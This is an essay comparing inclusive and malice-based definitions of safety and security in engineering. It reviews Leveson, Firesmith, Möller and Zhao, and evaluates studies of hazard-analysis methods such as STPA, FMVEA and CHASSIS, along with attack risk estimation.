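**Similarity.** OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of workplace safety, defines safety as freedom from the occurrence or risk of injury, danger or loss. This definition names no causes, which agrees with Leveson. People also call a street safe when muggings there are rare, which would be a mistake under Firesmith's definition. But few people would say that a delayed product launch made a company unsafe, although Leveson's list of losses includes such a delay. Firesmith's definition of security fits "airport security" well but not "job security", because people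 can lose their jobs without anyone wishing them harm.

One of Möller's examples seems to be a reason to exclude deliberate harm from the definition of safety. Suppose a traveller wants to know whether driving or flying between two cities is safer. Flying is safer according to the figures, but many of the single-car crashes were suicides. Möller thinks it would be wrong to count these when judging how safe the road is, even though the physical harm is the same as in an accident.

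However, an airline passenger would certainly want the figures for flying to include a pilot who crashed on purpose. What matters seems to be whether the person harmed chose the harm, rather than whether it was accidental or malicious. Which events to count also depends on why someone wants the figures, since a road authority deciding where to build barriers might well count the suicides. The example is therefore a good reason to choose carefully which events to count, but not to leave attacks out of safety.

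The inclusive definition is exact about causes only because it doesn't classify them, so an engineer who uses it never has to decide whether a cause was malicious. It is vague about losses, since different stakeholders will list different ones. Firesmith's definitions put each harm in one category once investigators know the motive, but establishing the motive may take months. Investigators may then disagree about whether a curious intruder or a thief who only wanted money was malicious.

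**Fruitfulness.** Some useful generalisations hold whatever the cause. For example, an overflow pipe that leads to an empty tank keeps liquid off the ground whoever or whatever left the pump running. Others, such as the rule that a blocked attacker will look for another route, hold only for people who want to get round a defence. Engineers who adopt Leveson's definition will still need a name for this second kind of cause. They could go on calling these security problems and treat security as a branch of safety, as zoologists treat fish as a kind of vertebrate. The disagreement would then be more about whether to organise the work around safety as a whole or around its branches than about meanings.

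The inclusive definition is simpler than Firesmith's scheme because it has one property rather than several. Carnap gave simplicity the least weight of his four tests, so this advantage matters mainly if the two definitions do about equally well on the other three.

| Test | Inclusive definition | Definition based on malice |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Fits "a safe street" but not a delayed product launch | Fits "airport security" but not "a safe street" |
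| Exactness | No line between causes, but an open list of losses | One place for each harm, but malice is hard to define |
| Fruitfulness | Supports rules about controls that work for any cause | Supports rules about opponents who adapt |
| Simplicity | One property | At least two properties, and a definition of malice |

The inclusive definition is clearly simpler and perhaps a little more exact. Neither definition fits ordinary language well. Fruitfulness should probably count most in engineering, but it depends on what engineers find and prevent when they use each definition, so it can't be judged from the wording alone.

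### What a count of aircraft hulls leaves out

Leveson's examples of narrow definitions come from particular industries. Commercial aviation has historically measured safety by hull losses, which are aircraft destroyed or damaged too badly to be worth repairing. The count doesn't change if turbulence breaks a flight attendant's leg but the aircraft lands undamaged, or if a propeller kills a mechanic on the ground. An airline that judged itself only by hull losses would have no reason to fit better restraints for its cabin crew.

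Industries that count only deaths and injuries have the opposite problem. A fire that destroys an empty aircraft in a hangar would not appear in their figures, although the same fire an hour earlier might have killed a maintenance crew.

Leveson similarly complains that security specialists concentrate on protecting information and mostly ignore other losses, such as a power station that stops generating or a spacecraft that cannot complete its scientific mission.

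She also says that some industries with serious political concerns, such as nuclear power, have proposed definitions that are politically useful but almost useless for design. She quotes none, but Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, gives an example from nuclear power that fits her description: "Safety is what provides protection, averts danger, fosters confidence." An engineer could not use this to work out how fast a coolant pump must run. Because the definition includes confidence, a company could also improve its "safety" by reassuring people, without making its plant any less dangerous.

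These examples show that a definition can hide a problem by leaving out losses, but the dispute with Firesmith is about which causes count. An airline that counts only hull losses could include aircraft destroyed by bombs, and its definition would then cover attacks as well as accidents but still very few kinds of loss. Firesmith could add broken legs and delayed launches to his list of harms and still separate accidents from attacks. The hull example is therefore a reason to count more kinds of loss, but Leveson needs other evidence that separating accidents from attacks does harm.

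Firesmith's own example of deliberate pollution serves her purpose better. Dividing the causes left neither safety nor security engineers clearly responsible for it.

### Whether safety means control

If usefulness were the only test, engineers might define safety as control, because they can provide control. *Definition of the concept of safety*, from Quebec's public health institute (INSPQ), comes close to this by describing safety as a state in which hazards and the conditions that lead to harm are controlled.

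In 2006 Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson argued that control should not be part of the definition of safety. In their sense, a person has more control over a risk when their actions more reliably affect how likely or severe the harm is. More control does not always mean more safety, though it can make people feel safer. Passengers, for example, would probably feel safer on an aircraft whose pilots could switch off the autopilot.

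Möller's counterexamples are nuclear power plants. One runs almost entirely by itself, while another depends on frequent decisions by poorly trained staff. The staff at the second plant have more control, but the automatic plant is safer. Better training would not necessarily reverse this result. At a third plant, excellent staff make adjustments by hand that a machine would make faster. They have a great deal of control and perform as well as people can, but their plant is still more dangerous than a well-designed automatic one.

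Control matters in these cases because it can make an accident more or less likely. Engineers should therefore investigate how much control to give people instead of settling it in advance by definition.

Leveson's theory explains losses as failures of control, but this objection would apply to her only if she treated good control as the same thing as safety. She doesn't. Her definition of safety mentions only losses, and she wants engineers to eliminate hazards where they can and to control only those that remain. If the chemical plant replaced its flammable liquid with one that cannot burn, it would be safer and would have less to control. Her "controllers" also include computers, so she can describe the automatic plant as well controlled even if its staff have little to do.

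Möller, Hansson and Peterson include harm, probability and *epistemic uncertainty*, which is how unsure people are of what they know, in their own definition of safety. Möller illustrates this with two bridges in a jungle. Local villagers say that the chance of the first collapsing is less than one in 10,000. Scientists inspect the second closely and put the chance at one in 5,000. A traveller might reasonably feel safer on the second bridge, because the higher figure is much better supported.

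Möller's thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006), defends this addition because it explains several common engineering principles that make little sense if safety is only the reduction of known risks. For example, replacing the flammable liquid also protects the plant from ignition sources that nobody had thought of, perhaps including an intruder with a lighter. Explaining such principles is the kind of fruitfulness that Carnap wanted from a definition. The example also gives some support to the inclusive view, since the replacement works whether or not the unexpected spark is deliberate.

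### Problems defined to fit the solutions

Bieder and Pettersen Gould, who edited the book that contains Leveson's chapter, think her definition may assume what she wants to show. She describes safety and security as problems of control, which safety engineers already have a method for solving, so her definition makes that method look suitable for security. The editors repeat a warning from the workshop that led to the book about "defining the problems based on our solutions".

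Leveson's definition of a hazard shows how this could happen. She limits hazards to system states that designers and operators can control, for what she says are practical reasons. But two other contributors to the book, Schulman and Boustras, point to causes of attacks that lie far outside any one organisation. An attack on a plant may begin with someone's radicalisation, which can take years and involve people who have never heard of the plant. A method that starts from the tank and its valves may protect the plant from this person, but it will not lead anyone to ask how they became dangerous.

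The editors also worry that people carry assumptions from one field to another without noticing. They give the example of a European advisory council for aviation research, which turned its safety working group into one for safety and security and included a large section on security in its 2017 research agenda. Yet specialists in one field or the other still do most of the research on how the two interact, using the ideas they already have. Safety specialists, for instance, expect everyone in an organisation to share information, which a security specialist might see as a weakness.

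The best reply is that engineers always define problems partly with solutions in mind, and that this does no harm if they measure success independently. Leveson's stakeholders can list the losses before anyone chooses a method. If the plant then has fewer fires, injuries and stolen files, the improvement is real, however the engineers defined the problem. A test is circular if it counts something that only the favoured method produces. For example, STPA will always find more unsafe control actions than a method that doesn't look for them, so finding many of them doesn't show that STPA is better. A flaw that STPA finds and testers then reproduce on the real equipment is much better evidence.

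This reply also defends the exclusive position, which is open to the same objection. Security specialists have methods for studying attackers, so they have a motive to define security in terms of attackers.

The reply still leaves a weakness in Leveson's position. Serious attacks on a particular plant are rare, so a company may go decades without learning from its losses whether it chose a good definition. Until then it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the number of flaws each method finds, and those who collect this evidence usually favour one method.

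### Who judges what is useful

Leveson leaves the choice of losses to the system's stakeholders but doesn't settle who they are. The owners of the chemical plant might list deaths, damage and lost production. People living downstream would add pollution of the river, and the night shift might add the strain of repeated false alarms. A definition that works well for the losses on the owners' list could work badly for those on the others.

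Even people who agree on a list may disagree about how to add up the results. Möller describes the steel cables that some authorities put along roads to stop cars from running off. The cables prevent many deadly car accidents, but a motorcyclist may be worse off hitting one than leaving the road. Because there are far more cars than motorcycles, the cables reduce the total harm while increasing the danger to motorcyclists. Möller doubts that a low total is enough to call the cables safe. A driver and a motorcyclist could agree on all the figures and still disagree about whether a definition based on the total was useful.

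A company and the public may want different things from a definition. Bieder and Pettersen Gould ask why a company should spend its own money to prevent an attack that worries society as a whole but is very unlikely at any one site. A definition of safety that leaves out attacks may be quite useful to such a company, because it keeps the safety budget for corroded pipes and broken sensors. It would be less useful to the government if every company adopted it and one was eventually attacked.

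Definitions can still be judged by their usefulness, but anyone who claims that one is more useful needs to say for whom and against which losses. Leveson's claim is strongest for someone who designs a physical system and can change how it works. She gives insurers and police less reason to adopt her definition, because they need to know whether a fire was an accident or arson. They would have to record the cause separately, which her definition allows but doesn't require.

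### One Chinese word for both

Chinese engineers already have a single word for safety and security, *anquan*. Zhao argues that this is a problem for them because Chinese has no standard way to write the difference down, so they have to work it out from context each time.

He draws on the work of Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who studied how classifications shape what organisations notice and record. Two engineers can quickly clear up a misunderstanding in conversation, but an ambiguity in a requirements template, a review checklist or a database field is harder to fix. For example, if the chemical plant's incident form had a single box for "*anquan* events", a manager looking back over the year could not tell how many of them involved intruders.

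Some technical terms become almost unreadable when translated literally into Chinese. "Safety-security co-assurance", the subject of Johnson and Kelly's framework, becomes "*anquan*-*anquan* co-assurance", and "security-informed safety" becomes "*anquan*-informed *anquan*". Functional safety, information security and cybersecurity all have established Chinese names, but the general concepts of safety and security do not have separate ones. Zhao asks where physical security and supply-chain security belong if security is only information security plus cybersecurity.

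He would keep *anquan* for safety, and he chose *anbao* for security because it is already familiar from diplomacy and public protection. He rejects *anfang* because it makes people think of burglar alarms and surveillance cameras. Laws and standards would keep their official names, and authors would add the new term at first mention. To the objection that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term, he replies that "firewall" and "sandbox" also came from outside computing.

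Zhao treats his proposal much as Leveson says people should treat definitions. He expects *anbao* to spread if it makes communication easier and to disappear if it doesn't. This is a weak test, though, because words also spread because they are fashionable or a ministry adopts them.

Leveson's supporters could accept Zhao's complaint about records without accepting his conclusion. The plant could keep one box for all *anquan* events and add a second for the cause, with entries such as "worn part", "operator's mistake" and "intruder". This would preserve the information Zhao wants. It would also give the case of the operator who switched off the alarm its own category, which separate boxes for safety and security would not.

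Engineers whose language has one word for both safety and security do not necessarily have one concept, so comparing them with other engineers would not by itself test the inclusive view that a single concept helps to prevent losses. *Anquan*, for example, seems to have two related meanings, which is why a phrase such as "*anquan*-*anquan* co-assurance" can make sense. If the word had only Leveson's broad meaning, the phrase would describe coordinating something with itself. German engineers, who have only *Sicherheit*, often borrow the English words "safety" and "security" when they need to distinguish them.

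The single word has not brought the two fields together in China either. Chinese standards for functional safety and information security form separate families, as they do elsewhere. This counts against the idea that a shared word leads to shared methods. It also counts somewhat against Zhao, because the people who wrote the standards evidently kept the subjects apart without a second word. But the evidence is weak on both points, since many of these standards follow international ones written in English.

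Zhao supports his argument with examples, not measurements. His main prediction is that reviewers who read only *anquan* are less likely to ask about attackers, as in his case of the self-driving car and the tampered software update. Researchers could test this fairly easily. They could give Chinese engineers the same safety case in two versions, one using only *anquan* and one using both words, and count how many in each group asked for a model of the likely attackers. A third group could read *anquan* with a note that it covered losses from any cause, deliberate or not. If that group asked about attackers as often as the group that saw both words, the problem would lie in the ambiguity of *anquan*, not in the inclusive definition. No such experiment seems to have been published.

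## Whether a joint analysis finds more causes of loss

Leveson's definition is useful to engineers only if looking for accidents and attacks together helps them find more ways for a system to cause a loss, or find them sooner. As evidence that it does, Leveson points to her hundred or so comparisons, all favourable, but she cites no source for the figure.

Some of the comparisons have been published. *STPA Primer*, a tutorial on Leveson's method of hazard analysis, has a chapter with data from real projects and experiments, and Leveson and Thomas mention many evaluations in their handbook. But Leveson's count also includes companies' studies of their own systems, which outsiders usually cannot check, and a company that saw no benefit would have had little reason to publicise the result.

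Much of the published work covers only accidents. *Hazard Analysis of Complex Spacecraft Using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Ishimatsu, Thomas and colleagues) applied STPA to a Japanese cargo spacecraft, the H-II Transfer Vehicle, and compared the results with the fault tree analysis that its engineers had used to design and certify it. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes how Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the aviation industry's recommended safety assessment, using an aircraft's wheel brakes. With STPA they found hazards that the standard process had left out, especially in software, human factors and operations. Leveson invented STPA and Thomas co-wrote its handbook, so advocates of the method took part in both comparisons.

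Ishimatsu and colleagues also had the advantage of studying a system that others had already analysed. A later analyst will often find something new, whatever the method. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor recalls that several authors, including Leveson, had drawn fault trees for the same textbook example, a pressure vessel, and that the contributor's own group then drew one that was "more complete" than all of theirs. The contributor also mentions that in 2010 Daniel Jackson analysed an example from Leveson's book with Alloy, a language for checking designs by logic, and found some things that STPA had not. Alloy is not one of the traditional methods that Leveson had in mind, so this doesn't contradict her claim, but it does make it less impressive when a later analyst finds more.

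### Twenty-one students and three safety methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner avoided this problem by having people analyse the same systems separately. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven and taught them STPA, fault tree analysis and FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis). In FMEA, analysts list the ways each component could fail and work forward to the consequences.

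The groups applied the methods to a train's door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time, so a strong group could not improve the results of only one method. For each method, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to list safety requirements for the software. One requirement for the train might be that the software must not open the doors while the train is moving.

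| Average result | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The students produced the most requirements with STPA. They took 32 per cent longer than with fault trees but reported 92 per cent more requirements, so the extra time does not fully explain the difference. They also came close to the two-hour limit, so more time might have increased STPA's lead. They rated the three methods about equally easy to use and to understand.

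Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the share in the first row "recall", which usually means the fraction of all real problems that someone found. They divided by the number of requirements that the students reported, so a danger that every group missed had no effect on the result. The three shares add up to 100 per cent, as they would if they had counted a requirement twice when two groups reported it. A method could therefore score well by producing long lists, and the published scores don't reflect how serious each requirement was.

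The second row may also favour STPA, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took their types of requirement partly from a scheme in Leveson's own book. The 21 participants worked in groups, so each method produced only three lists. The differences between the methods were statistically significant, but so few lists, written by students with little experience of safety analysis, are weak evidence of what professionals would find.

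This is still better evidence than most for STPA as a safety method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner knew of no earlier controlled experiment on these three methods. But nobody in the experiment looked for attacks, so it can't show whether accidents and attacks belong in one analysis.

### Three joint methods on a model boat

In a 2018 study, Torkildson and colleagues used Revolt, a one-twentieth scale model of a planned autonomous cargo ship, to test methods that cover both safety and security. The model is three metres long and weighs 257 kilograms. At the time, people still operated it remotely because it lacked the sensors to track other vessels.

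The team applied three joint methods in this order:

- With FMVEA (Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effect Analysis), analysts take the components one at a time and ask how each could fail and how someone could attack it.
- With STPA and STPA-Sec, they start from unsafe commands, as in the aircraft brake example.
- With CHASSIS (Combined Harm Assessment of Safety and Security for Information Systems), they describe how people will use the system, then how that use could go wrong or how someone could abuse it.

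FMVEA took about 55 hours, CHASSIS 82.5 and STPA 105. Drawing the diagram of who and what controls the boat took 30 of the STPA hours, more than any other step. Finding countermeasures took another 23, and without that step STPA would have taken about as long as CHASSIS.

Torkildson and colleagues acknowledge that these totals don't reliably show which method is more efficient. They applied FMVEA mainly to one component, the boat's central computer. For CHASSIS they concentrated on one activity, remotely operating and monitoring the boat, and for STPA they examined four kinds of command. They also knew the boat better when they applied the later methods.

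The team found different kinds of hazards with each method. With FMVEA, they mostly found failures of single components, such as a lost connection or an update that does not install. With STPA, they found more problems that arise between components or people, such as somebody setting a route for the boat before the dock has given permission, while other ships are leaving. CHASSIS helped most with the order of events, as when an operator starts work before completing the safety and security checks and the boat then responds late.

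The attacks followed the same pattern. The FMVEA results included jamming of the wireless connection, while the STPA analysis also linked jamming to a speed-change command arriving too late. FMVEA separates the two questions for each component, which can hide such connections between safety and security. This is a point in favour of Leveson's way of combining them.

Torkildson and colleagues conclude that STPA and CHASSIS can reveal more hazards than FMVEA, but they support this with examples rather than counts. They think another team would be more likely to reproduce results from FMVEA or STPA than from CHASSIS, which depends more on expert judgement, but they did not test this. They also had to adapt STPA, because it examines one command at a time and a boat avoiding a collision may have to turn and slow down at the same time.

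All three methods in the 2018 study are joint, so the study can't show whether a joint analysis finds more than two separate analyses would. It is better evidence of what a joint analysis can miss.

### How the search missed the data

The Revolt team's list of unacceptable losses included collision, fire, sinking, lost cargo, a failed mission and "loss of information". They therefore followed Leveson's advice to decide which losses matter without limiting the causes. The list covered secrets as well as physical damage, and the team found some threats to information, but they warned that STPA could miss others, such as badly encrypted stored data.

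The reason is how they searched. They started from four commands, which control the boat's position, speed, course and access to its systems. For each one, they went through combinations of the values that the boat's controllers use and asked when giving or withholding the command would be unsafe. These values don't include whether the boat's stored data is encrypted. The boat turns to port the same way whether or not an outsider can read its files, so no combination of values would lead an analyst to the missing encryption.

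Torkildson, Li and Johnsen's follow-up, *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (2019), studied the same boat. It combined STPA-Sec with each of five techniques from security and software design and counted the threats that STPA-Sec alone had not revealed.

| Technique | What analysts draw | Threats added |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow diagram | Where data enters, travels and rests | 5, mostly unencrypted links between components |
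| Misuse cases | How someone could abuse each normal use | 2, about data flow and encryption |
| Attack tree | The steps towards an attacker's goal | 1, from a closer look at tampering with the Wi-Fi |
| Business process model | The sequence of work | 1, a keylogger that a malicious operator installs |
| Social model | What people and services need from each other | 0 |

A keylogger records what someone types, and here it could reveal how the boat manoeuvres and what cargo it carries. This resembles the stolen recipe at the chemical plant, since the operator who installs the keylogger can learn this without disturbing the steering.

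The team then changed the order, drawing a fuller data flow diagram before looking for unsafe commands. The diagram included links that play no direct part in steering, such as a 4G connection. This revealed four more links where messages need protection: between the central computer and the small controllers that run the motors, between the remote control and the boat's controllers, between the remote control and the central computer, and between sensors such as cameras and the controllers. Tampering with any of them could lead to an unsafe command, so the extra search helped with safety as well as secrecy.

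Torkildson and colleagues recommend modelling threats with a data flow diagram both before and after the main STPA work. Their results support using the diagram more strongly than using it in that order. When the team put security first, they also drew a more detailed diagram, and the detail alone might account for the new findings. They were also studying the boat for a second time and already suspected where the gaps were. A second round of plain STPA-Sec, with the same number of hours, would have shown how much of the gain came from repeating the analysis. The follow-up doesn't give the total number of threats that STPA-Sec had found, so five more could be a large improvement or a small one.

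Even so, the omission clearly arose because the analysts used the list of losses to decide which outcomes to prevent, but a diagram of commands and feedback to decide where to look for causes. This matters for Leveson's case because an inclusive definition did not by itself produce an inclusive search. Someone could make the same mistake at the chemical plant by listing the theft of the recipe as a loss and then drawing only the tank, the valve and the control room.

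Leveson could reasonably reply that STAMP, the theory behind STPA, does not restrict control to motors and valves. Analysts could treat the software that decides who may read a file as a controller, with the constraint that outsiders never learn the boat's cargo. Missing encryption would then be one cause of a violation. But nothing in the procedure prompted the Revolt team to draw such a controller for the data they overlooked, and a method for teams of ordinary ability needs to do that.

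### A car battery and a digital key

The Revolt team had some help with this problem from an earlier study. *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (Schmittner, Ma and Puschner, 2016) applied STPA-Sec to the battery management system of a hybrid vehicle. It found that the method gave too little guidance on deliberate causes and left out data exchanges with no direct connection to the control of the battery. This omission made confidentiality hard to cover.

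Schmittner and colleagues proposed a list of prompts for deliberate causes, such as tampered feedback, and giving more attention to losses of confidentiality. They report that these changes helped them identify high-level security scenarios. The Revolt team used the prompts and listed loss of information among the losses, but still missed the unencrypted links. Better prompts evidently help less when the diagram omits what needs protection.

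Yu et al. (2021) present STPA-DFSec in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*. Analysts follow the four steps of STPA but diagram functions that process data, such as encrypting a message or checking a signature, instead of controllers and commands. They then ask how each function could be skipped, go wrong or take too long.

Yu et al. tried both versions on a digital car key, which lets a driver lock and unlock the doors from a smartphone. They began both analyses with the same losses and three vulnerabilities: strangers can operate the doors, the owner cannot operate them, and sensitive information leaks. They used STPA-DFSec to examine functions such as the one that encrypts data on the phone. An attacker might replace the encryption key with a forged one, or alter the program so that it reports success without encrypting anything.

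The comparison also gives Leveson some support. Using ordinary STPA-Sec, Yu et al. found a leak of the user's account name and password, which the phone sends when it registers with the maker's server. Registration was one of the commands in the control diagram, so the analysts examined the data sent with it and listed eavesdropping on the connection as a cause. Analysts can therefore use STPA-Sec to find a leak when the secret is sent with a command. Leaks are harder to find when the secret is in storage or passes along a link missing from the diagram.

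The developers of STPA-DFSec chose the digital key, a small example, and analysed it themselves. They excluded accidental hardware failures and development errors, so they compared two ways of searching for security problems and did not test a joint analysis. They suggest STPA-DFSec for people who design the technical structure and STPA-Sec for those who decide what the system should do.

### What counts as one cause

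Yu et al. found that STPA-Sec and data flow analysis can divide the same problem into different numbers of scenarios, which affects every claim about finding "more" causes. One STPA-Sec scenario, in which someone had maliciously modified the phone's software, corresponded to three in the data flow analysis: the encryption function is bypassed, its key is forged, or its algorithm is altered. A simple count would credit data flow analysis with three causes and STPA-Sec with one, although a single measure to protect the software might deal with all of them. Conversely, an analyst listing problems by command would record one weakness in a shared data channel three times if it affected registering, logging in and locking the doors.

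A study of a ship's ballast system shows that even the same method can produce different counts. Ships take on or pump out ballast water to stay balanced, and the wrong amount can damage or sink them. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues, 2022) lists 16 unsafe control actions for the command that starts the ballast pump. Several differ only in whether the engine controller is compromised by a person interfering with it, a component failing or an outside hacker taking over. In Leveson's procedure, these would be three causes of one unsafe action.

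Sahay and colleagues compared STPA-Sec with STRIDE, a checklist of six types of attack such as spoofing and tampering, and with CORAS, a method for assessing computer security risks. Each method produced a different set of threats, so Sahay and colleagues recommend using all three together, with the threats from STRIDE as a starting point for the other two. This is sensible, but almost any comparison in which each method finds something the others miss would lead to the same conclusion.

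Carreras Guzman, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method*, took more care to keep what was learned in one analysis from influencing the other. Two independent teams studied the same design for an autonomous ship, one using an extended form of STPA and the other using UFoI-E (Uncontrolled Flows of Information and Energy), which concentrates on energy and information that escape control. According to DTU RiskLab's *Comparison of risk assessment methods for Cyber-Physical systems*, the effort was similar and each method was more complete in some areas than in others. Again the researchers recommend a combination. With only one team for each method, however, a difference between the teams can look like a difference between the methods. DTU RiskLab also developed UFoI-E, so its researchers, like STPA's advocates, were comparing their own method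 with a rival.

The clearest result in STPA-Sec's favour comes from Lee's (2018) MIT thesis, *A system theoretic approach to cybersecurity risks analysis of passenger autonomous vehicles*. Lee found more hazards and more effective requirements with STPA-Sec than with CHASSIS, particularly where people, organisations and machines interact. Lee then checked the recommendations against a past vehicle hack and judged that those from STPA-Sec would probably have reduced the risk. This is a better test than counting hazards because it uses a real attack, though it would be stronger if Lee had finished the recommendations before the hack became known. Lee also suggests adding CHASSIS to track information through its life in the system, which is where the Revolt team found STPA-Sec weakest.

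### Recent changes to the search

Work since 2024 has mostly produced new versions of STPA. In *The Cyber Safe Position*, Gkoktsis and Peters (2024) add a repeated search for root causes to STPA so that engineers can consider safety, security and resilience together. Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues (2017) had also proposed a method, in *STPA-SafeSec*, and used it for a joint analysis of part of a power grid. Demonstrating that a method works on an example is useful, but it does not show that another method would have done worse.

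John Thomas has rewritten STPA's last step, the search for causes. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives scenarios a fixed form, like the one for unsafe commands, to help beginners who get stuck and to give reviewers a way to find gaps in an analysis. *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, an MIT slide presentation from 2024, lists trials in aviation, communications and software, including work at Google and Qualcomm, and reports that the new approach revealed overlooked causes "in all cases".

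These results come from STPA's developers, and the trials share the weakness of other repeat analyses of a system. They are still relevant because Thomas changed only how the analysts searched, and they found more causes of loss without needing a wider definition of safety.

### An experiment on definitions

Engineers can learn something about how to search for causes of loss from the comparisons of joint methods, but none of these comparisons tests whether safety and security should share a definition. The next table shows what the researchers varied in the main comparisons.

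| System | What differed between the analyses | Causes considered |
|---|---|---|
| Train doors, car brakes and collision warning | Three safety methods | Accidents |
| Revolt, 2018 | Three joint methods | Accidents and attacks |
| Revolt, 2019 | Added diagrams, and the order of the work | Accidents and attacks |
| Digital car key | A control diagram or a data flow diagram | Attacks |
| Autonomous ship | Two joint methods and two teams | Accidents and attacks |

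In each row, everyone used the same definition but the methods differed. If STPA does better than fault trees, it may be because analysts using STPA look at interactions between working parts. They could also do that under Firesmith's separate definitions, with a safety team using STPA for accidents and a security team using it for malicious acts. An engineer could also accept Leveson's definition and use data flow diagrams. Leveson presents the definition and the method together, so readers can easily credit one with the success of the other.

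An experiment could separate them by varying both. Suppose researchers recruited teams of two safety engineers and two security specialists, and gave every team the design of the chemical plant's tank. All the teams would have the same number of hours and, because the dispute is about causes, the same list of losses, including the theft of the recipe.

Half of the teams would receive the inclusive definition and look together for any cause of any loss. The other teams would receive definitions that separate accidents from malice, and each would split into a safety pair and a security pair. Within each half, some teams would use STPA with a control diagram and the rest would use a data flow diagram.

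Independent engineers would plant flaws in the design beforehand, so that the researchers knew what there was to find:

- a worn part that could fail without anyone's help
- a valve reading that an intruder could forge
- a nuisance alarm that a well-meaning operator would switch off
- a stored copy of the recipe that outsiders could read
- a safety measure and a security measure that defeat each other

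The last flaw would test whether merging the analyses hides conflicts. Graders would count the planted flaws each team reported, without knowing which definition or method the team had used. Testers could check any other reported flaw on a working model of the plant, so teams would gain nothing by listing imaginary problems.

The experiment would need to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose that teams under the same conditions typically differed by 15 percentage points in the share of flaws they found, and that the researchers wanted to detect an average difference of 10 points between the definitions. The usual formula gives the number of teams needed for each definition:

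n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 ÷ 10)² ≈ 35

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The experiment would therefore need about 70 teams, or 280 people. The same teams could also be used to compare the methods, since half would use each one. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had nine group reports in all, and most of the other studies had one or two teams.

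The teams with separate definitions are split into pairs, so they differ from the inclusive teams in who talks to whom as well as in the definition they use. The researchers could add a third set of teams that use the separate definitions but work at one table. If these teams did as well as the inclusive teams, the benefit would come from working together, and supporters of the middle position could get it without changing what "safety" and "security" mean.

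If the inclusive teams found more flaws with both kinds of diagram, that would support Leveson's definition in a way the present evidence cannot. If teams with data flow diagrams found the exposed recipe and teams with control diagrams missed it, whichever definition they used, the diagram would matter more than the definition for that kind of loss. The Revolt studies make this second result likely. They provide much less evidence about the forged valve reading, which leads directly to an unsafe action. The inclusive definition might help most there, by prompting safety engineers to consider an intruder at all.

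## Whether the risk of attack can be estimated like the risk of failure

Once analysts have found the ways a plant could suffer a loss, its managers must decide which ones to spend money preventing. They usually rank accidents by risk, the combination of probability and severity. Suppose the chemical plant's tank has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of overflowing and catching fire by accident, and a fire would cost 50 million euros. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of 50,000 euros a year, which the managers can compare with the price of a better sensor.

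Expected loss does not show how severe a single event could be. A leak that cost exactly 50,000 euros every year would have the same expected loss as the fire, but the company could survive the leak and might not survive the fire. Many engineers therefore use a *risk matrix*, a table that keeps probability and severity on separate scales. The American military's version rates probability from "frequent" to "improbable" and severity from "catastrophic" to "negligible".

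A shared definition of risk looks like natural common ground for safety and security, because managers could weigh a fence against a relief valve if attacks fitted into the same table. In their chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book, Blokland and Reniers want a shared definition for industrial parks, where a disaster at one company can spread to its neighbours and managers need to mean the same thing by risk. They start from ISO's definition of risk, "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", and define safety as a condition in which negative effects on objectives are unlikely. Security is the same condition for negative effects that somebody intends.

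Blokland and Reniers do not conclude that both fields can estimate risk in the same way. Safety specialists have plenty of statistics because similar accidents happen in many places, but attackers keep inventing new tactics. Norway's standard for risk assessment defines risk as a combination of likelihood and consequence, while its security standard defines risk as the relationship between a threat to an asset and the asset's vulnerability to that threat, without mentioning likelihood.

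### Two sensors with the same password

Suppose the tank has two level sensors, and each fails once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together once in a million times (1,000 × 1,000). This is the usual reason for buying a second sensor.

Accidents can also make this calculation wrong. If a power cut disables both sensors on 1 in 10,000 occasions, they fail together about a hundred times as often as the calculation suggests. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, describe the same problem in software. Experimenters had separate teams write versions of a program, hoping that the versions would fail independently. The versions often failed on the same inputs, although using several was still much more reliable on average than using one.

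An intruder makes it more likely that both sensors fail together, as with the alarm and pump cut-off that technicians adjusted from the same laptop. If both sensors still have the same factory password, anyone who knows it can switch off both. The intruder can also open the inlet valve at the same time, whereas an accident requires the overfilling and both failures to coincide. Even if intruders caused only 1 in 100,000 of the occasions when the plant needs its sensors, they would cause ten times as many double failures as independent faults would.

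Extra copies of a system still help against some attackers. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the internet's 13 root name servers, the computers at the top of the system that turns web addresses into numbers. Attacking all the buildings that house them would take nearly 13 times the effort of attacking one, and so would guessing a different password for each server. But if all 13 shared a defect that opened a back door, an attacker who got into one could get into the rest with almost no extra work.

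Littlewood and Strigini also show how to calculate what a second, different protection adds. They consider two programs, A and B, that watch a network for intruders:

chance that both miss an attack = (A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the programs tend to miss the same attacks and negative if each catches what the other misses. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of attack, and program A misses 10 per cent of the first kind and 50 per cent of the second, or 30 per cent on average. Suppose program B also misses 30 per cent on average. If the two were independent, 9 per cent of attacks would get past both. That figure is 13 per cent if B has the same miss rate as A for each kind of attack, and 5 per cent if B's rates are the reverse of A's.

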